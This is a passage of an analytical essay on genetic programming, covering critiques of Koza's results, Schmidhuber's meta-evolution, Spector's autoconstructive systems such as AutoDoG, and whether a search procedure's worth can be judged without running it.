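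Their climber starts with a program that consists of a single input. At each step it picks a random node and replaces it with a random input or a random operation (AND, OR, NOT or IF). If the new operation takes more arguments than the old one, the climber adds random inputs, and if it takes fewer, it deletes branches at random. Juels and Wattenberg ran it 100 times and compared the results with 54 of Koza's runs, which used a population of 4,000:

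| Fitness evaluations | Koza's runs that had succeeded | Hill-climbing runs that had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | not reported | 61% |
| 40,000 | 28% | 98% |
| 60,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 100% |

The climber needed 19,235 evaluations on average. Koza had reported an average of 46,667, about 2.4 times as many, for another series of 21 runs with a slightly different selection scheme. Part of the difference comes from population size. After 40,000 evaluations, a population of 4,000 has been through only ten generations, while the climber has tried 40,000 changes one after another.

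Juels and Wattenberg also explain their result in a way that limits what it implies. With their way of changing programs, no Boolean formula scores strictly better than all its neighbours, so a hill climber that accepts ties can always move, and the trap that Koza's argument relies on does not exist. Circuits and lenses may well have such traps, because changing one component can spoil a design until several others change to suit it.

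Their second problem was job-shop scheduling, in which each job has to visit a set of machines in a fixed order and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The hill climber again did at least as well as a published genetic algorithm. Juels and Wattenberg then built a new genetic algorithm that used the climber's representation of a schedule, and it did best. On a standard problem with ten jobs and ten machines, the average finishing times were 977 for the published genetic algorithm, 966 for the climber and 956 for the new genetic algorithm. So a population did help once people had found a good representation.

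These experiments undermine the multiplexer as evidence for genetic programming, but they have little bearing on Koza's later inventions. Koza classes the problems of that period as toy problems, and neither Lang nor Juels and Wattenberg tried hill climbing on an analog circuit, a lens or a controller. The fair test for the low-pass filter would give a hill climber the same functions, simulator and 21 million evaluations. Without such a comparison, Koza's record strongly supports the claim that evolutionary search can find these designs, but it is weak evidence that the search needs crossover or a population.

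### What more computing power bought

Sceptics can also cite Koza's table of computer systems, in which the Pentium cluster was about 68 times as fast as the Parsytec machine but produced the same number of human-competitive results, 12.

The machines' different periods of use explain part of this. The newer machine produced its 12 results in about two years, while the older one took about five. The newer machine was 68 times as fast and produced results at 2.5 times the rate, six a year compared with 2.4. If both machines ran all the time, the newer one used about 27 times as much computation for the same number of results.

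Koza answers that the later results were harder, and the tutorial gives some good examples. Most of the Parsytec's circuits could be evaluated in SPICE by their response at separate frequencies, while many of the cluster's circuits had to produce the right output from moment to moment. The cluster also evolved general solutions, in which the component values are formulas rather than fixed numbers. One designs low-pass filters for nine cut-off frequencies between 1,000 and 100,000 hertz. Another takes two frequencies as inputs and builds a high-pass or low-pass filter, depending on which is larger. A general solution covers many single designs, so counting results understates what the faster machine achieved.

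This reply is partly convincing, but Koza has no independent measure of difficulty. The progression from twentieth-century to twenty-first-century patents shows only that the later patents are newer, and a circuit from 2001 is not necessarily harder to evolve than one from 1934. The number of results also depends on how many problems the group chose to attempt.

Even on Koza's reading, the returns are modest. Each step up takes a tenfold increase in computation, so steady progress requires exponential growth in computing power. Koza regarded this as good news in 2010, when Moore's law, the regular doubling of the power of computer chips, seemed likely to supply that growth. It would be much less attractive to anyone who had to pay for each tenfold increase, or whose evaluations already took a lot of computation.

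### Programs with loops and memory

Most of Koza's inventions came from programs that build something step by step and then stop. In *Why evolution is not a good paradigm for program induction*, Woodward and Bai (2009) discuss more general programs, which can repeat instructions and store intermediate results. They argue that evolution works well in nature because of properties that computer code lacks.

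One of these is robustness. Organisms survive many changes to their genes, while a small change to a program can ruin it. A program might sum a list by setting a total to zero, then looping through the list and adding each number to the total. If a mutation changes the addition to multiplication, the answer is always zero. If it moves the first instruction inside the loop, the program returns only the last number in the list. If it removes the instruction that moves on to the next number, the program never finishes. All three programs are one step away from a correct one, but their scores barely reflect this, so selection has little basis for favoring them.

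Crossover has a related problem, which Woodward and Bai describe as a lack of context. When plants and animals reproduce, the parents' chromosomes exchange matching stretches, so a gene usually keeps the same kinds of neighbours. Subtree crossover can move a branch from any point in one program to any point in another. In a formula, the moved branch at least still computes a number, but in a program with memory it may depend on a variable that the new program uses for something else or never sets.

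To support the argument, Woodward and Bai reviewed the literature and found no evolved program with more than two nested loops (loops inside other loops). This is a low limit, since the simplest methods of sorting a list already use two and the standard way to multiply two matrices uses three. They add that people tend to overrate natural evolution as a problem solver, because evolution itself created many of the survival problems it has solved.

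Koza tried to make loops easier to evolve by restricting them. In one design, a loop can only go through a known, fixed set of items, such as the amino acids in a protein, so it always ends. One program evolved this way identifies the parts of a protein that sit inside a cell membrane. It uses a single loop, three evolved subroutines and a few memory cells, and it had an error rate of 1.6% on proteins not used to evolve it. The program is useful, but it stays well below the ceiling. The software repairs by Stephanie Forrest and colleagues are further evidence that code can tolerate some random changes, but their search started from human-written programs that already did most things correctly.

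The critique does little to weaken the results for circuits, lenses and antennas, because their programs do not need loops and a circuit with a slightly wrong capacitor value still filters to some extent. It is a stronger objection to the claim in Koza's 1992 book that virtually every problem in artificial intelligence can be recast as a search for a program, and that genetic programming can conduct that search.

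The difficulty of evolving nested loops is also a serious problem for anyone who hopes to evolve a whole search procedure. Ordinary genetic programming has three nested loops, which run over the generations, the programs in each generation, and the fitness cases for each program. Woodward and Bai found no evolved program with more than two. Edmonds avoids the difficulty by evolving only the operators, and van Rijn and colleagues do so by combining modules that people wrote.

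### The record after 2010

Koza's count ended at 76 in a 2010 paper that also forecast a growing flow of results. That paper is the latest journal article under Koza's name in the Genetic Programming Bibliography. The best continuous record since then is the Humies competition. GECCO's *Humies Awards at 2026 Genetic and Evolutionary Computation Conference* invited entries for the 23rd awards, with $10,000 in prizes, and the organisers have already issued a *Call For Entries* for 2027.

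The competition shows that researchers still obtain results they consider human-competitive, but it is not a good measure of how many, because researchers enter their own work and the number of prizes does not grow with the number of good results. It also accepts work that uses other evolutionary methods, such as two entries on soft robot design in the *21st Annual Humies Awards*, held in 2024. Irina Maliukov and colleagues entered work that used genetic programming to evolve assembly code, the low-level language of processors, for an adversarial environment. Researchers have continued to produce such results, as Koza expected, but the awards cannot show that their number has grown with computing power.

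Some of the clearest industrial uses have been in data analysis and software maintenance rather than in inventing hardware. The last entry on Koza's 2010 list is a system by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson that searches for formulas that fit experimental data and has recovered known laws of physics. Schmidt founded a company, Nutonian, to sell it under the name Eureqa, and the software company DataRobot bought Nutonian in 2017. In 2018 Facebook introduced SapFix, a tool that uses related search methods to propose fixes for crashes in its apps. Engineers approve or reject each fix. In both cases, scoring a candidate takes little computation, and a person can check the result before relying on it.

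Language models are now much stronger than genetic programming at writing ordinary software. They are trained on huge amounts of text and code, and can write a program from a description in plain English. In 2022 Dominik Sobania, Martin Briesch and Franz Rothlauf compared genetic programming with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant based on a language model, on standard sets of short programming problems. The two performed about equally well, but genetic programming needed many examples of correct inputs and outputs, took far longer, and often produced bloated code that was hard to understand. Language models have improved greatly since then, and genetic programming is no longer a serious alternative for most programming tasks.

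Genetic programming faces the limit that Woodward and Bai describe mainly because each run starts from random programs and has to find everything by search, including how to write a working loop. A language model does not face this limit because it has learned from millions of loops that people wrote.

Koza's AI ratio for a language model depends on which human work counts. The ratio is far higher than for genetic programming if only the work for one problem counts, because the user may type no more than a sentence. Counting the training data as well makes the human contribution vastly greater than what Koza's group put into its experiments. A sceptic who discounts the evolved filter because people supplied SPICE and 15 functions should therefore discount a language model's programs even more.

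Genetic programming does not need examples of good solutions if it has a reliable way to score candidates. It therefore remains useful for problems like NASA's antenna, where a simulator can score a design unlike any in a textbook. Researchers also combine genetic programming with language models by using a model to generate the changes in an evolutionary search.

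## The case for letting a search evolve its own procedure

Koza's group set the rates of variation for its lens runs by hand, because it knew that the choice of glass mattered more than recombining branches. Someone would have to reconsider the rates for the next problem. A search that could change its own procedure might make such choices itself, and might also find better ways of making programs than the crossover and mutation that people gave it. Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for this in 1987, mainly on the ground that a fixed procedure does not improve with experience. Lee Spector later added an argument from biology and worked for more than fifteen years on systems that tested it.

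### Genetic programming applied to itself

The Prolog programs that Schmidhuber, Dickmanns and Winklhofer evolved in Munich solved only simple tasks. In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber (1994) recalls that he soon wanted something better than the "trivial" mutation and crossover that produced them. He devised a scheme called meta-evolution, which uses several pools of programs. Programs in the lowest pool attempt the task. Programs in the second pool rewrite those in the first and are rewarded according to how well those programs then perform. Programs in a third pool rewrite those in the second, and more pools can be added in the same way. In later slides, Schmidhuber (2017) describes the scheme as genetic programming "recursively applied to itself".

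Schmidhuber gives the reason for so many levels in his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). He argues that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning. A good learner needs many strategies, each suited to particular circumstances, and they are too varied for a programmer to write them all. A system should therefore treat every problem as at least two problems: solving it, and improving the strategies it uses to solve it. Improving a strategy is also a problem, so the same reasoning applies to it, and there is no obvious level at which to stop.

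Schmidhuber came to find the separate levels unnatural, and the thesis also explores merging them into one. The system starts with a few simple strategies written in a language that lets it inspect and change all its relevant parts. It applies these strategies to themselves, and evolutionary pressure favours changes that help it cope with its surroundings. One inspiration was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that reportedly discovered some rules of thumb for discovering rules of thumb. Schmidhuber later objected that such systems either could not change many of their own essential parts or had no convincing way of assigning credit, which means working out which earlier change led to a later success.

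Schmidhuber acknowledges in the thesis how little it demonstrated. He implemented a simple self-extending language and put it under pressure to organise itself, but the results contained no concrete case of self-reference. He judged the computers of the time clearly too weak to make one likely within a reasonable time, and offered the work more as inspiration than as practical guidance. That obstacle has since shrunk a great deal. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, Schmidhuber (2020) estimates that computation was 100,000 times as expensive in the 1990s, when he returned to the problem, as in 2020.

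### What a fixed procedure fails to learn

One of the 1995 report's two complaints about genetic programming and related methods is that random mutation and crossover are "dumb" strategies, because they stay the same regardless of the search's earlier results. Even if a run has produced thousands of broken programs by cutting at the wrong kind of place, it will keep cutting there just as often.

The other complaint is that these methods ignore the time spent on learning. Suppose one way of making new programs reaches a good formula after 1,000 evaluations and another reaches the same formula after 50,000. The formula gets the same score in both cases, so the faster way gains no advantage. Schmidhuber wanted the system to maximise its reward over its whole life, with every computation counted, so that learning faster would increase the total reward.

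Both complaints rest on the fact that learning depends on regularities. Nearly all possible relations between inputs and outputs are so irregular that knowing some of the outputs doesn't help predict the others, and no method can learn them. Learning works in practice because the tasks people care about have regularities. Each learning method exploits particular kinds of regularity, which its designer determines by choosing the method. Schmidhuber wanted a system that could discover the regularities in its tasks for itself and adapt its way of learning to them.

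He concedes that this freedom gives the system far more possibilities to go through, because it has to search for ways of learning as well as for solutions. He expects a conventional method with suitable knowledge built in to be faster on many toy tasks. He hopes that what the system learns about learning will make up for the slow start if it runs for long enough.

Two small experiments illustrate the idea. The system chose each instruction according to a set of probabilities, which some of the instructions could change. In one experiment, it had to set each of 30 variables to its own number, so that variable 7 contained a 7, and every 1,000 time steps it received a reward equal to the number of variables it had right. After a million rewards, its average reward reached 23.7 out of 30. With the self-modifying instructions disabled, the average stayed at about 1.4. In the other experiment,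 a small maze, self-modification cut the average trip from start to goal from 12,637 time steps to about 80.

These differences are large, but without the self-modifying instructions the system had almost no way to learn anything. The experiments therefore show that it could learn by changing itself, but not whether it learned faster than a good fixed method would have. Schmidhuber presents them as illustrations and makes no comparison with other systems. The system also could not change its top-level rule, later called the success-story algorithm, which undid any self-modification unless rewards came faster after it.

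### The argument from natural reproduction

In *Towards practical autoconstructive evolution*, Spector starts his argument by saying that researchers have very little idea how best to generate offspring in standard genetic programming. He says they have no idea how best to do it in richer languages with loops, several data types and subroutines. He expects such languages to become more important, so this gap in knowledge will matter more.

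Organisms reproduce in different ways, and those ways evolved without a designer, together with the organisms that use them and in the environments where they use them. Spector reasons that if evolution found good ways of varying living things, it might also find good ways of varying programs. He goes further in a later set of slides, *Genetic Programming with Autoconstructive Evolution*, concluding that an evolutionary process that can itself evolve should be able to solve more and more difficult problems.

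The biological record is more mixed than this suggests. Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, point out that life forms share many mechanisms of variation, conserved for billions of years, while others differ between organisms and change over time. An engineer could take that as a reason to keep most of the procedure fixed and let only a little of it evolve. The analogy also gives no estimate of how long the process needs, and a run of a few hundred generations is very short compared with biological evolution.

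Evidence from artificial life also suggests that allowing reproduction to evolve is not enough to ensure that it does. In Avida, a platform on which small programs copy themselves and compete, programs can in principle contain their own methods for varying their offspring. In practice, they nearly always make exact copies, and the platform adds random mutations. Spector and colleagues report that evolved methods of variation rarely appear there and that nobody has seen them contribute significantly to evolution.

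Spector proposed autoconstruction, in which a program's only children are the ones its own code builds. The way programs reproduce therefore has to evolve along with the programs, and the system doesn't need a full run to judge each way of reproducing.

### A language that tolerates damage

A program that builds programs at random will mostly build nonsense, so autoconstruction needs a language in which nonsense still runs. Push was designed partly for this purpose. Each instruction takes its inputs from the stack for the relevant type of data, and if the stack holds too few items, the instruction does nothing. Two programs, shortened from an example of Spector's, show the effect:

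```
(2 3 integer_mult true false boolean_or)

(2 boolean_and true integer_div false 3 boolean_or integer_mult)
```

Both programs leave 6 on the integer stack and *true* on the Boolean stack. The second has the first's operations in a different order, plus two extra ones, boolean_and and integer_div, which have no effect because each has too few inputs when it runs.

This partly answers Woodward and Bai's objection that small changes ruin code. A damaged Push program still produces an answer, and a limit on the number of steps stops any endless loop. But the answer may be wrong, and the same damage to a program's method of reproduction may also ruin its descendants.

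### Why the early systems stalled

Pushpop, the earliest of Spector's autoconstructive systems, began with random programs and had no hand-written ancestor to supply a method of reproduction. While the system scored a program, that program produced one potential child for each test case. The system then used tournaments to choose which programs' children would enter the next generation. Programs could also run their own tournaments to choose mates, and could use a mate's code both to build children and to compute their answers.

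Pushpop could solve only easy problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2 from examples. Its solutions were often hard to understand because programs could rely on other members of the population. The system was more useful for studying reproduction. Spector found that adapting populations had more distinct species, and that their mothers and children differed by a fairly steady amount, much more than near-copies would. Selection for solving a problem had apparently also favoured reliable ways of producing variety.

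Its successor, AutoPush, was meant to be easier to analyse and better at solving problems. Programs had one parent and made children only when the system called for them. The system also preferred parents whose lineages had recently changed in performance, and blocked births from lineages that had improved too little. It found formulas such as x³ − 2x² − x, and its simpler design let Spector trace how a successful lineage had reproduced. In outline, with r for a random instruction:

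```
Ancestor:                P      makes  (r P)
Six generations later:  (A B)   makes  ((r (A)) (r (B)))
```

The ancestor made a child by adding one random instruction to the front of its own code. Its descendant had two parts and added a different random instruction to each. The solution appeared one generation later and inherited the new method. This is a clear case of evolution changing how a program reproduces, although a single lineage cannot show that the change helped to find the solution.

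Spector and colleagues did not find it surprising that standard genetic programming outperformed these systems. Standard runs start with competent operators written by people. An autoconstructive run has to discover and preserve a good way of making children while also searching for a solution. The two searches depend on each other. If nearly all children are broken, selection has few working programs to choose from, and better ways of making children spread slowly. In their view, the early systems never reached the threshold at which self-improvement could sustain itself.

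### How AutoDoG builds a child

AutoDoG, short for "Autoconstructive Diversification of Genomes", was the system that Spector and colleagues introduced in 2016. It makes each child as follows:

1. The system selects two parents and places the genomes of both on a stack.
2. It switches off any instructions that would read the problem's inputs, and switches on the ones that produce random numbers.
3. It runs one of the two parents as a program. The instruction set includes 25 instructions for handling genomes, which can copy a stretch of one genome into another, for example, or delete a gene or replace it with a random one.
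4. The genome that the program builds in this way becomes the proposed child.
5. The child has to pass a diversity test before it can enter the population.

Earlier systems mostly edited finished programs with nested brackets. AutoDoG instead edits a genome, a sequence of genes that the system later translates into a program. Each gene holds an instruction and a marker for where blocks of code end, and another marker can silence the gene without removing it. This representation makes programs easier to change in small steps and makes it more likely that an instruction such as an if-test will have a block of code to act on.

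Building children also became a separate phase. A program can use random numbers to vary its children, but when the system scores it on the problem, the same instructions return fixed values, so its answers are repeatable.

The new way of choosing parents, lexicase selection, does not add up a program's errors. It shuffles the test cases, keeps only the programs that do best on the first case, then keeps the best of those on the next case, and continues until one program is left. Suppose three programs have these errors:

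| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| R | 5 | 0 | 4 | 9 |

A tournament among all three would always pick Q, which has the lowest total. Lexicase selection picks P when case 1 comes up first, R when case 2 does, and Q when case 3 does, so each becomes a parent a third of the time. P is the worst on average, but it has solved a case the others have not, and its code may be useful to a descendant. Spector and colleagues thought the extra variety might matter especially for autoconstruction, which has no hand-written mutation to restore variety once a population has lost it.

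The last change was the diversity test. A program can obey the older ban on exact copies and still reproduce in a way that doesn't help the search. AutoDoG runs each proposed child, with itself as its mate, to produce a few temporary offspring. These must all differ from the child and from one another, and they must not all differ from the child by the same amount. A program that always adds exactly one instruction to itself fails, because its offspring are all equally far from it.

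If a child fails, the system replaces it with a random program. If the random program also fails, the system adds an empty genome to the population instead. So after the first generation, every non-empty program has shown that it can produce varied offspring.

The test cannot detect whether those offspring will vary their own children in new ways, which the evolution of reproduction requires. Spector (2016) calls this property "recursive variance" in *Work in Progress on Autoconstructive Evolution* and lists a test for it as still under development.

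### What AutoDoG achieved in 2016

The main test was a programming exercise called Replace Space with Newline. Given a line of text, the program must print it with every space replaced by a line break and return the number of non-whitespace characters. AutoDoG found a general solution in about 5–10% of runs. No earlier autoconstructive system had solved a problem this hard, and the group had never seen a randomly generated program solve it.

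Hand-designed operators did much better than autoconstruction. The best published rate at the time was about 50%, and by that October Spector reported that ordinary PushGP could reach about 95%. He added that autoconstruction took longer because it had to evolve the evolutionary process along with the solution.

The exercise is also easier in Push than it sounds. Spector and colleagues describe it as requiring conditionals and some form of repetition, but a simplified solution in Spector's slides contains neither:

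```
(\space char_dup exec_dup in1 \newline string_replacechar
 print_string string_removechar string_length)
```

The language already has instructions to replace every occurrence of one character in a text with another, and to remove every occurrence of a character. A solution only has to make two copies of the input and apply these instructions in the right order. AutoDoG's success is therefore weak evidence that autoconstruction can get past the limit on nested loops.

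Spector and colleagues compared one successful AutoDoG run with one successful ordinary run to see whether reproduction had evolved. They measured how many edits separated each child's genome from its parent's. In the ordinary run, the number settled after the first generations and stayed below about 200. In the AutoDoG run, half the children were within 20 edits of their parent, but other groups differed by far more, some by nearly 2,500. In some lineages the genomes kept growing until they reached the maximum of 800 genes, while in others they shrank almost to nothing and the lineage died out.

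The lineage that solved the problem began in generation 91 with a random program, which the system inserted because a child had failed the diversity test. It later split into two branches. Genomes stayed at about 100 genes in one branch and grew slowly towards 200 in the other, which produced the solution.

This shows that many ways of reproducing arose and competed within one run, but not that they got better. The winning lineage inherited nothing directly from the 90 generations before it, although it may have picked up useful code from its mates. Spector and colleagues call the comparison anecdotal and say they do not know which of the four new features made the difference. Lexicase selection is an obvious candidate, but it also improves ordinary genetic programming, so AutoDoG might have beaten its predecessors largely because it chose better parents.

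### The results of 2017

A year later the success rate had risen sharply. In *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*, Spector and Moscovici (2017) describe three changes. The most important was probably a new set of higher-level genome instructions. A program could now call a ready-made mutation, such as "add random genes throughout at this rate", and supply the rate, rather than having to assemble the mutation from single-gene edits.

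They also introduced random deletions, which they first called entropy and later decay. After a program builds a child, the system deletes each of the child's genes with a probability of 0.1. All new material still has to come from the program's own method of reproduction, so a lineage that adds too little gradually disappears. Finally, they biased the choice of parents towards younger lineages.

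With all three changes, 75% of 20 runs solved Replace Space with Newline within 300 generations, and all of them had solved it by generation 628. The success rate on Mirror Image, which asks whether one list of numbers is the reverse of another, was 80%. The following year, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2018), in *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion*, published figures for several hand-written operators on the same problems, which allow a comparison:

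| Way of making children | Runs | Replace Space with Newline | Mirror Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoG, 2016 | not reported | 5–10% | not reported |
| AutoDoG with the 2017 changes | 20 | 75% | 80% |
| Older hand-written operators | 100 | 58% | 87% |
| Replacing genes at a high rate | 100 | 92% | 100% |
| Adding and deleting genes separately | 100 | 87% | 100% |

Spector and Moscovici conclude that autoconstruction can succeed as often and as fast as ordinary genetic programming. This seems fair for the older operators, but 20 runs are too few for a precise comparison. Fifteen successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of about 53% to 89%. The bias towards younger lineages might also have helped an ordinary search, so autoconstruction may not account for all of the gain. Spector and Moscovici call the new results preliminary in the abstract of the talk.

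Their more striking claim is about String Differences, a problem in which a program must list the positions where two texts differ and the characters found there. According to the July slides, nobody had solved it with ordinary genetic programming despite many attempts, but autoconstruction had solved it three times. It is the only problem they name as solved by autoconstruction alone. They do not give the number of runs, so the success rate is unknown.

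Autoconstruction did not remain the only method to solve String Differences. In a later version of the slides, Spector adds that ordinary genetic programming had since solved it once, using a method of adding and deleting genes that autoconstruction had discovered. The published record is also inconsistent about whether the problem had been solved. In 2018 Helmuth and colleagues tested 25 of the 29 problems in the standard collection and left out four, including String Differences, saying that nobody had ever solved them. They counted only programs that also passed tests not used during evolution. This might explain the discrepancy, but Spector's slides describe the first evolved solution as general.

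### From an evolved operator to a written one

The method that first solution used to make its children may be the programme's most useful product. It added random genes throughout the genome at a rate of about 0.092, and decay then removed a tenth of the result. On average, a genome of 100 genes grew to 109.2 and then shrank to 98.3. The lineage had evolved a rate that nearly balanced the losses and gave each child many changes.

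The operator that Helmuth and colleagues published in 2018 works in almost the same way. It goes through the genome and adds a random gene beside each existing one with a certain probability, then goes through the longer genome and deletes genes with another probability. To keep the average length constant, the rates have to satisfy

deletion rate = addition rate / (1 + addition rate)

so an addition rate of 0.09 calls for a deletion rate of 0.0826. They also tested a version that shrinks genomes slightly, with rates of 0.09 and 0.1, which are practically those of the evolved solution.

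Helmuth and colleagues explain why separate additions and deletions might help. Suppose a genome ABC needs to become ADC, and losing A or C would be fatal. If mutation can only replace genes, it has to swap B for D in a single step. If it can also add and delete them, the genome can pass through AC, ABDC or ADBC, and selection may favour one of these intermediates.

In 100 runs per problem, the version that keeps length constant did significantly better than the older operators on nine of the 25 problems, and the shrinking version did so on eleven. Neither did significantly worse on any problem. Part of the gain came from changing more genes at once, since replacing genes at a rate of 0.09, nine times the usual rate, was significantly better than the older operators on six problems. None of these new operators uses crossover.

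If autoconstruction did lead the group to this operator, it is a success for the idea that evolution can find procedures people have overlooked. But people share the credit, because they had imposed the deletions, set their rate at 0.1, and written the instruction for adding genes. The toolkit also already contained an instruction that both added and deleted genes. Evolution selected the instruction and found a good value for its rate. Koza's low-pass filter was similar, in that people supplied ready-made functions and the search found the right combination.

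It also weakens the case for continuing to use autoconstruction. Once people knew what worked, they could write it as an ordinary operator and give it to every program from the first generation, so that each run didn't have to rediscover it. Autoconstruction would be worth the extra trouble only if the evolved procedure kept changing in useful ways during a run, and the group has not shown that it does.

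The group's own research has moved in other directions. Spector's *Publications* lists books and papers up to 2025, and no title from 2020 onwards mentions autoconstruction. Many of these concern lexicase selection or other ways of evolving code, though a 2024 chapter on "self-programming" Boolean networks suggests that the underlying interest has survived. The most closely related recent work is *Effective Adaptive Mutation Rates for Program Synthesis* (2024), by Ni and Spector, which keeps the hand-written operator for adding and deleting genes but lets its rate adapt. Spector once predicted that the most powerful practical systems of the future would be autoconstructive, and called the prediction "bold (unsupported!)". It remains unsupported, since the group's best results have come from a hand-written operator.

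## The case that a search procedure cannot be judged without running it

Helmuth and colleagues compared their operator for adding and deleting genes with older ones by running each operator 100 times on each of 25 problems, which is 2,500 complete runs per operator. A meta-level search has to evaluate hundreds or thousands of candidates, so its prospects depend on how many of these runs it can avoid. Sceptics think it can avoid very few, because a search procedure's code rarely shows how well it works. They add that the runs are likely to take more computation than a better procedure would save.

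### What a procedure is worth

A search procedure gives different results on different problems, and also on the same problem with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a computer's random choices). Its worth is therefore an average:

W(A) = E[R(A, p, s)]

Here R(A, p, s) is the result procedure A reaches on problem p with seed s, within a fixed budget of evaluations. E is the average over all seeds and over the problems that people want the procedure to solve. If R is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, W is the success rate. In a 2005 Usenet discussion, *Meta Genetic Programming*, a programmer proposed evolving whole genetic programming systems and planned to score them this way. Each system would get a variety of problems and a set amount of time, and its score would be the average fitness it reached over a series of runs.

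The problems belong in the definition because no procedure is good at everything. Toussaint (2003), in *The evolution of genetic representations and modular adaptation*, starts from the result that every search strategy is as good as random search unless one assumes the problem has some structure. W therefore depends on the problems as well as the procedure's code, and anyone predicting it has to reason about both.

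The result of a run can seldom be predicted without carrying it out, because each step depends on scores from the step before. In the run that evolved the low-pass filter, the parents of generation 1 were mostly circuits that had scored well in generation 0. Predicting their children requires those scores, which come from simulating the circuits. Generation 2 depends in the same way on the scores of generation 1, and so on for 32 generations. Somebody who worked out every generation on paper would have carried out the run by hand. A prediction saves work only if some regularity makes it possible to skip steps.

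Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025), in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems*, take the same view of evolving operators. They consider the outcome of self-modifying code generally unpredictable, and think evolution can improve operators only because it measures fitness after they have been applied.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

The best-known result about judging programs from their code is a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. If a property depends only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

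No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a good search procedure. For any program Q, one can build a combined program that runs Q, ignores its output and then runs a good search procedure. The combined program is a good search procedure if Q eventually stops, but it never finds anything if Q runs forever. An algorithm that recognised every good search procedure could therefore be used to determine whether any given program stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

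The theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. A method could still recognise some good procedures and give no answer about the rest, or answer correctly for every member of a limited family. For instance, the 4,608 algorithms of van Rijn and colleagues are a finite list, so a table could hold the right answer for each, although someone would still have to find those answers.

For genetic programming, the most important exception is a time limit. Anyone can test whether a procedure solves a given problem within 50,000 evaluations, with a given seed, by running it up to that limit. In the Usenet discussion, Kent Paul Dolan objected that the proposed system probably amounted to a solver for the halting problem. But the system would run each candidate for only a set amount of time, so it did not have to determine whether a candidate would ever stop.

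Restricting the question to programs that always stop does not make it decidable if it covers infinitely many inputs. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves this for programs that output a single bit. For any program Q, another program can take a number n, run Q for n steps, and output 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This second program always stops, but a general method for telling whether such programs ever output 1 could again be used to tell whether Q stops.

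Lu proves a similar result about comparing two programs. If they differ on some input, trying one input after another will eventually reveal it. If they never differ, the trials go on forever, and no general method can always supply a finite set of tests that would prove the programs equivalent. Lu adds that many particular families of programs have easy proofs, and that these results set no upper limit on practical improvement.

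### Running times proved on paper

Researchers have calculated W for some simple procedures and problems without running the procedures. The standard example is OneMax, in which a candidate is a string of n bits and its score is the number of ones.

One-bit search starts from a random string. At each step it flips one randomly chosen bit and keeps the change unless the score drops. If i zeros remain, the next flip hits one of them with probability i/n, so the search needs n/i steps on average to get rid of another zero. A random string has about n/2 zeros. Adding up the waiting times for all of them gives an expected total of about

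n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n/2))

steps. For 500 bits, the sum in brackets is 6.10 and the total is 3,050.

A close relative, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, flips every bit independently with probability 1/n. In about 37% of its steps it flips nothing, and in others it flips several bits at once. The chance that it flips one particular zero and nothing else is at least 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718, so with i zeros left, the expected progress in one step is at least i/(e·n). *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) derives from this in a few lines that the expected time grows no faster than n log n. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) gives the expected time almost exactly.

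Carvalho Pinto and Doerr (2018), in *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms*, ran both procedures 100 times on strings of 500 bits, which allows a comparison with the formulas:

| Procedure | Main terms of the formula | Predicted evaluations | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit search | n × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n/2)) | 3,050 | 3,050 |
| (1+1) evolutionary algorithm | e·n·ln n − 1.8925·n | 7,509 | 7,569 |

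So mathematics alone shows that one-bit search is about 2.5 times as fast as the (1+1) algorithm on this problem. It also gives a more precise answer than the experiment, because the (1+1) algorithm's running time varied by 22% of its average from run to run, which leaves an uncertainty of about 2% even after 100 runs.

Proofs can settle design choices too. LeadingOnes is a problem in which the score is the number of ones before the first zero. If the (1+1) algorithm flips each bit with probability p, its expected time on this problem is

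((1 − p)^(1−n) − (1 − p)) / (2p²)

The search takes the fewest evaluations, about 0.77n², when the rate p is about 1.59/n, compared with 0.86n² at the usual rate of 1/n. A mathematician can find this 10% improvement by minimising a formula, but a meta-level search would have to find it by trying different rates.

A proof can cover infinitely many procedures at once. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr show that a simple genetic algorithm with crossover needs fewer evaluations on OneMax, on average, than any algorithm in a broad class that uses only mutation. Their count for the genetic algorithm leaves out children that are exact copies of a parent. Running the algorithms could not establish this result, because nobody could test the whole class.

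These successes depend on very simple problems. Anyone who reads the definition of OneMax can write down the solution. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr acknowledge that evolutionary algorithms are most useful where thorough mathematical analysis fails, and that a problem that can be analyzed usually has a special-purpose algorithm that works much better. The proof for one-bit search works because the chance of improvement depends only on the number of zeros. Nobody has a comparable formula for the chance that the next change to a circuit will improve its voltages in SPICE. The proofs show that a search procedure can sometimes be judged without running it, but they help little with the problems on which people use genetic programming.

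The Gödel machine that Schmidhuber (2003) proposed in *Goedel Machines* searches for proofs about its own code, and rewrites part of itself only when it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. Such rewrites are the best possible, within the limits of what mathematics can prove. In *Darwin Godel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the proof requirement impractical and replace it with experiments. In their system, a coding agent (a language model with tools for editing and running code) changes its own program, and the system tests each new version on programming tasks.

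### How much time analysis can save

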